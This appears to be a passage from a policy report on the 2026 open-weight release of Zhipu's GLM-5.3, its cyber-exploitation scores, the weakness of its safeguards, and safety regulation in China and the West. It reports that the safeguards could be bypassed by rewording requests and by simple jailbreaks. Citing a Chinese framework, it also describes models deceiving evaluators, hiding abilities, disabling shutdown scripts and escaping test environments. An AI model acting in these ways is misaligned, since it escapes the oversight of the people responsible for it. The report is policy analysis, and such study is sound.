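Even that test could give too low an estimate, because other people can train the model further. According to Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. Its score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, was 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another well-funded developer could in principle have made similar gains with them. Zhipu built a large collection of training environments to achieve its gains. Few criminals could do the same,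 but a rival laboratory or a government might.

The Seoul text allows open release, and AISI lists benefits such as private hosting, lower costs and safety research that requires access to the weights. A company can publish weights and keep commitment IV as long as the model isn't very dangerous without its safeguards. Whether Zhipu's 2026 models met that condition depends on what they could do.

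### How capable was GLM-5.2?

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on 70 short cyber tasks. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

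AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. One network has about 20 machines. A complete attack on it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

From these results AISI concluded that the two open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

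AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks, and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The open models were also cheaper than Opus 4.5. A run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

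CAISI separately reached nearly the same result, finding GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6. The British result makes bias an unlikely explanation, though CAISI, as an American agency, has some interest in how a Chinese model compares with American ones. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 57.2%.

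Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, judged GLM-5.2 more favorably, finding it on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Their results do not necessarily contradict CAISI's. Models tend to score close together on finding flaws and much further apart on exploiting them, so results depend heavily on which skill is tested.

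### Would it refuse?

SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the signatories' frameworks in 2025, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on both kinds of task.

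CAISI's tests show that GLM-5.2 had some safeguards. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks from ExploitBench, which involve building attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose.

The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 reacts to how a request is worded. If SaferAI's tasks read like ordinary technical work, the two sets of results are consistent. Such a safeguard stops careless or inexperienced users who state their motive, but a competent attacker would leave it out.

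GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence of weak refusals, not of an ability to help someone make a weapon.

CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place for all of these tests and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Someone who downloads the model can remove that training first.

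According to CAISI, Zhipu reported no results for cyber capabilities or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2. Two months later, it published cyber scores for the model as a baseline for GLM-5.3. Either Zhipu had not run these tests before it released the weights, or it had run them and kept the results private. Four of the fifteen models that the Chinese institute CAICT tested in 2025 were Zhipu's, but those tests were too early to cover GLM-5.2.

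### Tang Jie's case for openness

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, treated the release of GLM-5.2's weights as a matter of principle. In a June statement reproduced in *GLM 5.2 Is Out*, a Hacker News thread started by aloknnikhil, he regretted the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" and argued that high walls must never enclose the path to artificial general intelligence. He was apparently referring to Anthropic, which had briefly limited access to some of its models after the US government asked it to suspend their use by foreign nationals.

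Tang made the argument at more length in an internal memo in July, which Bloomberg described in a report carried by Business Standard. He wrote that genuine security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers, and that Zhipu would push the limits of intelligence while "making frontier capabilities as open and widely accessible as possible". He also wrote that AI should serve national strategic purposes, and that Zhipu would put technical progress ahead of quick profits for the next two years. Its priorities would include autonomous agents and models that train themselves entirely.

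Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, noted that the timing was awkward because Reuters had just reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models. Tang may therefore have been arguing with his own government as much as with Anthropic.

An event that same month gave his argument its best support. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Safeguards on American frontier models prevented Hugging Face from using them to investigate, so it used GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't. He argued that the industry "shouldn't open-source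 dangerous capabilities".

Others defend openness for reasons largely unrelated to cybersecurity. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute said the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a massive concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). The article also describes a dispute between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Nvidia sells chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both men are also defending their businesses.

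Tang's claim about oversight is the weakest part of his case. In open-source software, many people can look for flaws, and users install the fixes. When outsiders discover that an open-weight model is dangerous, its developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch. Broad oversight can therefore reveal a danger that nobody can remove. The memo, at least as Bloomberg described it, also did not name any capability too dangerous to publish. A company can believe in openness and still set such a limit, as Zhipu had promised to do in Seoul.

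### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, about a month after reports of the memo, Zhipu announced that it would keep the weights of GLM-5.3 private for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) attributes the delay to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Selected security partners would get access first, in controlled environments.

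Accounts differ on what other customers could use in the meantime. Axios describes a tiered programme restricted to the partners, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model as available to subscribers and through Zhipu's paid interface before the weights came out. If the second account is right, Zhipu deployed GLM-5.3 immediately and delayed only the release of the weights, which could not be undone.

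The model card says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", which is only partly convincing. Zhipu had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, so the company intended some improvement. Zhipu's own figures suggest that the surprise was in the harder skill of exploiting vulnerabilities.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
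|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 36 | 80 | 216 |

All five models scored within eight points of one another on CyberGym. On the two exploitation benchmarks, GLM-5.3 scored far higher than its predecessor and beat Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, which signed neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments. GLM-5.3 still trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin.

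The figures come from the developer, but CAISI's measurements give some reason to trust them. On ExploitBench, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 three points lower than Zhipu did, Opus 4.8 about two points lower, and Kimi K3 at 32%, almost exactly Zhipu's number. If Zhipu's score for GLM-5.3 is about as reliable, an open model had come within several points of Mythos Preview's 57.2% four months after Anthropic announced that model. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat that jump, and GLM-5.3 nearly did so on this benchmark.

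A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously used safety to justify delaying the release of weights. They saw this as a sign that the management of open-weight risks in China was becoming more sophisticated (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). The delay was a real change from June, when Zhipu had published GLM-5.2 without any cyber results. Zhipu was also publicly admitting that a model it wanted to sell was dangerous, which companies are reluctant to do.

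Zhipu does not appear to have connected the delay with its promise in Seoul. The model card doesn't mention the commitments, and neither do the Axios and DeepLearning.AI accounts of the launch. The card also doesn't include a threshold or results from the two weeks of safety tests. Zhipu assessed a risk and added safeguards before release, which is partly what commitments I and III require, but there is no evidence that it did so because of the commitments.

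### What two weeks could achieve

Zhipu said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring protect only the service that Zhipu runs. Zhipu acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The delay could still have helped if it gave defenders time to fix their software. Zhipu reported that its models had already found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them decades old. Around the launch, it had disclosed 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to news.baeke.info (2026). This was presumably to let developers fix them first. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 two weeks later could use it to look for the same flaws. Some developers may have finished their repairs by then, but it seems unlikely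 that most had.

Anthropic gave defenders much longer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted partners, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting software. A company that sells access can keep such restrictions for as long as it likes, but Zhipu had promised to publish its weights, so its restrictions were temporary from the start.

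In simulated tests for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The researchers concluded that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", though they acknowledged that it could also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose both the tests and the comparison, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak is plausible, because CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2.

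OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the launch that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat. It cites a joint American and British evaluation from July, in which Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. The evaluation is good evidence about Kimi K3 but weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, whose ExploitBench score was 22 points higher.

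The larger problem with the delay is that Zhipu announced its length before the tests were finished. Commitment IV requires a process that can end in a decision not to release. Zhipu may have been ready to extend the two weeks if its partners had found something alarming, but it did not say what findings would have led it to do so. It also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, apparently while still holding back the main model.

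The full weights are now public. The model's Hugging Face page has shown 410,074 downloads in a single month and lists 37 compressed versions. Some downloads will be repeats, but there are still far too many copies for Zhipu to retrieve.

### Did MiniMax do anything similar?

There is no public record of MiniMax delaying or restricting a model because of a severe risk, and the Concordia AI researcher's remark also suggests that it had not publicly done so before August 2026. The company may never have had a reason to, because the British and American studies of leading open models concentrated on Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Without a published threshold or comparable outside tests, nobody can tell whether MiniMax's models were safely below any reasonable limit or the company didn't check.

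Delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights are also not unusual in China. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3 before it released the weights. But the reason Zhipu gave for delaying GLM-5.3's weights was new.

### Can a company exceed a threshold it never published?

There is a good argument that Zhipu could not have breached commitment IV. Each company chooses its own threshold, so if Zhipu has none, there is nothing for GLM-5.3 to exceed. Zhipu never agreed to be held to Anthropic's threshold or to one chosen by critics. Even if it had published a framework, it could have set the limit high enough to allow the release, as Lark could have done. The alarm over GLM-5.3 was about cyberattacks, while the two examples of severe risk that ministers gave in Seoul were chemical or biological weapons and loss of human oversight.

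Zhipu could also argue that the commitments don't cover its models because they aren't frontier AI. AISI and CAISI both put GLM-5.2 some months behind the best closed models. But this argument is hard to defend given Zhipu's own publicity. Tang presented GLM-5.2 as frontier intelligence for everyone, and the company advertised GLM-5.3 as state of the art at finding vulnerabilities.

The opposite argument starts from commitment II, under which Zhipu promised to set thresholds. If commitment IV has no force until a company sets them, the company can escape its most serious promise by breaking an easier one, which the signatories can hardly have intended. On this reading, a company without a threshold must still ask whether the risk of a release is tolerable, and must withhold the model if it cannot honestly say yes. Zhipu evidently recognised that GLM-5.3 raised this question, or it would not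 have delayed releasing the weights. It then released them even though it knew that users could remove the main safeguards.

This second reading is closer to the purpose of the commitments, but it doesn't establish that Zhipu broke commitment IV. The company may have concluded in good faith that the benefit to defenders outweighed the danger, or that attackers would soon have equally capable tools anyway. It may also have an unpublished threshold that GLM-5.3 did not reach. If the model did exceed one, only Zhipu and perhaps its regulators would know. Zhipu's failure to publish thresholds is much easier to establish. Because of that failure, outsiders can't tell whether the release broke commitment IV, so Zhipu shouldn't get credit for keeping it either.

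Zhipu could have based a usable threshold on ExploitBench, a test it already runs and whose scores it publishes. For example, it could have promised not to release the weights of any model that scored above 50% until independent testers had confirmed that the most serious flaws the model could find were fixed. GLM-5.3, at 54.4%, would have exceeded that limit. With a limit of 60%, Zhipu could have released the weights on the same day and kept its promise, and critics could have argued about whether 60% was too high.

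## 2025 and 2026: disclosure becomes law in the West while China relies on state standards

By the time Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, the largest American developers were legally required to publish a safety framework, under a California rule that took effect in January 2026. The European Union had written similar duties into a code for the most capable models, and New York's version takes effect in January 2027. China has also added rules, but the binding ones mostly concern content and ordinary product safety, and its documents on severe risks are mostly guidance.

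Zhang and colleagues say the voluntary frameworks informed the Western legislation in all three places, as supporters of the Seoul commitments had hoped. But lawmakers in California and New York adopted the promise to publish safety frameworks without the promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks could not be kept below set thresholds.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes binding obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category based on a model's size and capabilities. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet these obligations. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show compliance some other way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the obligations, including with fines, in August 2026.

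Signatories of the Code write a safety framework before they put a model on the European market. The framework has to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company divides each risk into tiers based on capabilities it can measure. At least one tier must describe capabilities that the company's models haven't reached yet, and the company estimates when they will. Under the Seoul commitments, companies only had to assess how close a model was to a threshold, without forecasting when it would get there.

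The Code also gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Between full evaluations, companies must run lighter tests at points fixed in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing power.

Most of this information goes to the Commission's AI Office. The public gets only a summary of the framework, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code makes it much harder for companies to go without a framework, but it does less than the Seoul commitments to make frameworks public.

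The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and its open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest Chinese models are therefore probably large enough to fall under the European rules. It is unclear whether they include any model from Zhipu or MiniMax, or whether either company has signed the Code.

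### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, is closer to what companies promised in Seoul. Every large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes when a model crosses a threshold. The capabilities named in the law include helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, and evading the developer's control. Companies must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

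New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same text as California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents and sets the maximum penalty for repeat violations at $3 million, compared with $1 million in California. Neither amount would hurt a company like Google. A December 2025 federal executive order targeted state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress.

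SB 53 covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached that level as of 20 October 2026. The California law therefore almost certainly does not cover Zhipu and MiniMax, and New York's probably does not either. OpenAI falls under the California law because it trained GPT-6 Astra with about that much computing power, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

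A limit based on computing power is easy to apply but can fail to cover dangerous models. GLM-5.3, for example, became much better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws without a new base model. Many Chinese developers also use designs that activate only a small part of a large model at a time. These need less computation for a given number of parameters, so a dangerous model can stay below 10²⁶ operations.

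Most American signatories large enough to be covered by the laws already had frameworks, so the laws mainly changed what happens when a company withdraws or ignores its framework. Under the Seoul commitments, the company faced criticism at worst, but California can now fine it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its commitment to pause development when its safety measures were inadequate. That commitment was the best-known of its kind, and many other frameworks had followed the earlier version of the policy.

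Zhang and colleagues summarise the company's reason as a collective action problem. If one careful company stops, it bears the whole burden while its competitors carry on, and the danger may hardly fall. The danger may even rise if the careful company loses its influence over how others build AI. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

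METR's policy director saw the change as a further sign that society is unready for AI catastrophes, according to Zhang and colleagues. He also worried that losing "binary thresholds", limits that a model has either crossed or not, would lead to a "frog-boiling effect". When a model crosses such a limit, the company has to decide whether to stop. Without one, each model may look only slightly riskier than the last, and the company may never face that decision.

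Anthropic's argument is serious, and METR anticipated it in 2023 with its escape clause for companies whose rivals would not slow down. But METR meant that clause as a last resort, and the Seoul text has no such clause. Commitment IV applies whether or not competitors stop, so Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with what the company signed. Signatories may change their approaches over time, but that probably doesn't allow them to drop the central promise.

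The American laws do not replace that promise. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, but the framework doesn't have to include a point at which the company stops. A company can be punished for breaking a strict promise it has published, but not for declining to make one, so lawyers may advise companies to promise less. There is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic, whose stated reason was about competitors, but the incentive will apply to every future revision.

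The European Code is stricter on this point. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withhold or withdraw it. This is fairly close to commitment IV. The company again judges the risks itself, but a regulator can now question its judgement.

### What binds in China

China regulated generative AI before the EU or California did. Its binding Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require companies to register and complete a security assessment before launching a public service. They also cover how companies handle and label training data, and they allow regulators to inspect both the data and the algorithms. A standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns the general requirements into specific tests for 31 kinds of risk, but it is recommended rather than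 mandatory.

These rules can keep a product off the market. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, finished the measures, according to Outlook India. No company did anything comparable because of the Seoul commitments. But the tests mostly concern content, rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues see the numerical pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 as a sign that regulators would be willing to limit capabilities. That may be too optimistic, because regulators can limit how often a chatbot gives forbidden answers without judging how dangerous the underlying model is.

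The table shows which of the main Chinese documents bind companies and which deal with severe risks.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Not explicitly |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | April 2025 | Recommended | No; content, rights and reliability |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Binding | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risk |
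| AI ethics review measures | April 2026 | Binding | Extra expert review for certain high-risk projects |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Yes, including cyberattacks, deception and loss of control |
| Agent safety standard | Drafting approved in July 2026 | Mandatory once finished | Partly, for agents that exceed their permissions |
| AI export controls | Proposed in October 2026 | Draft, but registration already binds | Yes, for technology that leaves China |

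The ethics rules are the least known of these outside China, but they may be more important than they sound. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. California lawmakers did not require such a review. However, a company can use its own committee, and the government has yet to publish many details, including standards for assessing risk. A committee could approve a frontier model without testing whether the model helps people build weapons.

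The Interim Measures may not cover the release of open-weight models. They apply when a company provides a service to the public in mainland China, and publishing weights alone may not clearly count as a service, the technology analyst Poe Zhao said in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Zhipu's own chatbot needs an assessment, but if Zhao is right, the company may not need one to publish the weights.

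### From Framework 1.0 to 3.0

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the documents that treat severe risks most seriously, including the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the committee wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, which might lead it to compete with humans for control.

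Version 2.0 followed a year later. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), by SESEC, a European standards project in China, describes its finer classes of risk and new principles for grading them. The grade depends on where people use a system, how widely, and how capable it is. The committee also warned about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle. It recognised that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment considered this a significant admission but found the response unsatisfying, because the committee proposed only to strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread from open models to products built on them.

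The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), it drafted the text with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Parts of the new version resemble a Western lab's list of concerns. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It mentions reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of others that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

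The committee is now blunter about open models. It says that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for about two weeks, has this problem. The committee is nearly as critical of closed models, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards.

Version 3.0 is still only guidance. Zhao points out that the committee asks developers to check safety during training but gives no independent evaluator a legal right to be present. The committee's opening principles call innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and it proposes studying common guidelines on catastrophic risks rather than adopting limits. Not all official bodies share its concern. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely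 in the near term.

There are conflicting signals about whether China will turn its guidance into law. In April 2026, articles in state media argued that it was too early for a single national AI law because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, said that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

### A mandatory standard for agents

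China's next binding safety rule will probably concern AI agents. In July 2026 the standards administration approved drafting of a mandatory national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), in the newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News, called it the world's first mandatory national standard for agent safety. China Mobile, which signed the AIIA commitments, leads the drafting with a standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

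The drafters want to turn general red lines into requirements that a laboratory can test, which regulators could use to decide which products may enter the market. They are concerned with agents that leak information, exceed their permissions, misuse tools or depart from the user's intent. Such behavior could cause serious harm, and the work overlaps with research on loss of control. But the standard will apply only to agents offered to the public, so it would not cover an agent that a company uses internally to build its next model. There is also no sign that it will address biological weapons.

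### Export controls as an accidental threshold

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. Exporters would need a licence for 17 of the AI technologies and could not export the other six. The ministries took comments until 15 November, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The list was still a draft on 17 November, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). However, one part has been binding since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of any listed technology in advance, including licences that let foreigners use a model's weights.

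Under the draft, a frontier model's weights and source code would need a licence if the model meets any of three criteria:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety

Zhipu has no model with two trillion parameters, but the last criterion is so broad that a successor to GLM-5.3 could easily meet it.

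The proposed bans are more relevant to severe risks. Colville lists AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and replicating itself. With such bans, a government would in effect set a threshold of danger above which companies may not send the technology abroad. Zhipu promised in Seoul to set a threshold for itself and withhold AI that exceeded it, but did not publish one.

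Its scope is very different, though, because the ban would protect foreigners from a model that a company could still sell in China. It would not apply to technology that is already public, so it could not restrict the weights of GLM-5.3. It is also hard to tell which models would be banned and which would need only a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that a licence would be enough for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities and can serve both attackers and defenders. Zhipu would presumably describe a future GLM model in those terms.

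The ministries' motives are mixed. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and stop non-state groups from attacking infrastructure. But ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. The promise of automatic licences for open-source AI supports that interpretation, since a government that mainly feared dangerous models spreading would probably examine open releases most closely. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, described the proposal as "not the end of open weight".

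### A Chinese template with yellow and red lines

A Chinese company that wanted to publish thresholds could use a domestic framework instead of copying an American one. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* as an example for developers to adopt. It divides risk into three zones. When a model approaches a "yellow line", developers strengthen protections and oversight before continuing work. A "red line" marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release.

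The invented company Lark could use the same system. Its existing threshold, a 20-point rise in the share of novices who complete the laboratory tasks, would become the red line, and it might add a yellow line at 10 points. A model that produced a 12-point rise would prompt extra security and another trial while there was still time to act.

The template covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One of its biological red lines is a model that makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents, and the two organisations recommend measuring this with public tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills. They also advise companies to predict a model's capabilities before training begins. The template, which Chinese researchers wrote for Chinese developers, is more specific than anything in the AIIA commitments.

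No company is publicly known to have adopted the Shanghai template. Almost a year after its release, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A company could be using the template internally, but outsiders wouldn't know where it had drawn its red lines. A month after the Shanghai template came out, METR (2025) published a comparable example based mainly on the European Code. Companies have a practical reason to use METR's version because it helps them prepare for a legal obligation, while the Shanghai template isn't tied to one.

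Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make safety frameworks mandatory for frontier developers. They adapt their argument to Chinese law, which already divides emergency response into four phases, the first two being prevention and monitoring. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A framework with thresholds would fit into the first two phases, so regulators could present it as an extension of a Chinese system rather than an import.

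### Why the countries diverged

Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 policy documents from China and the United States in their original languages. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the study, American labs define dangerous capabilities and test for them in their frameworks, while Chinese labs acknowledge these practices but have not adopted them systematically. This acknowledgement and the existence of the Shanghai template make it unlikely that ignorance explains the difference.

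Legal pressure explains only part of the gap in disclosure. Twelve signatories had published frameworks by March 2025, before the EU finished its Code and about ten months before SB 53 took effect. Some may have acted in anticipation of the Code, since drafts were already circulating, but several American companies had published in 2023 and 2024. The law better explains why the gap may last. In 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause, but California law required it to keep publishing a framework, while no Chinese law requires Zhipu to publish one.

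State oversight is probably the main reason for that silence. Chinese companies answer to regulators who can inspect their data and delay their products, so they gain little from publishing a framework for outsiders. This would explain why Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed in Seoul, behave like the three Chinese companies that did. It also fits the domestic pledge, in which companies promised procedures and left limits to others. The companies may be leaving the hardest decisions to the state, which has not yet made them. Oversight is a good substitute for publication only if regulators check for severe risks, and as of June 2026 no binding national rule required such checks.

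A shortage of money or computing power is a less convincing explanation. Zhao notes that financial pressure can speed development up or slow it down. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed companies whose investors want growth, which is a reason to release models sooner, but a company that can't pay for enough computing power may have to postpone training. Neither effect does much to explain whether a company publishes thresholds. Good tests for biological risk are expensive, but a company can publish what it would test for, and when it would stop, without spending much.

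Open weights probably matter more. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* explains that open release brings Chinese start-ups attention, investors and talent. It also helps companies that lack the chips to serve many users while training their next model. A company that depends on open release has more to lose from a firm threshold than one that sells access, because it can't rely on filters and monitoring to reduce the remaining risk and might have to give up the release altogether. This gives it a reason to avoid firm limits but doesn't make them impossible, since Meta published a framework with thresholds while releasing open-weight models. Mistral, which also releases open models, published none.

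The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* reports that the Chinese government may introduce graded controls on open models to balance their risks and benefits. Zhipu now has no domestic reason to write a framework, but it would have one if the strictest grade required companies to publish thresholds.

Foreign law might be the first to require a Chinese company to publish a safety framework. Zhipu already offers its models through Amazon's cloud service in the United States. If the company grew large enough and trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, California's law would probably apply to it. If Zhipu then published a framework while its Chinese competitors still had none, that would be evidence that legal pressure influences companies much more than it has appeared to so far.

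## 2024 to 2026: company pledges and talks between governments

California can fine an American developer that ignores its own safety framework, but it can't guarantee that Chinese developers will also hold back. Only the U.S. and Chinese governments could agree to mutual restraint. In January 2025, when they had agreed on very little about frontier AI, Singer suggested that American and Chinese companies act first, providing "temporary scaffolding" until their governments set up a permanent arrangement.

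By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about AI, a channel for reporting incidents and, according to President Trump, some joint guardrails. There is little evidence that the Seoul commitments led to these agreements.

### The case for companies going first

Singer saw pledges as an informal consensus among developers that governments could build on later, and didn't expect them to replace regulation. Companies can agree on a text without first settling disputes about chips, tariffs or Taiwan, and they know more than diplomats about how to test a model. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign in Paris and publish safety frameworks alongside Western ones. MiniMax and 01.AI did sign, but no Chinese signatory had published a framework by June 2026.

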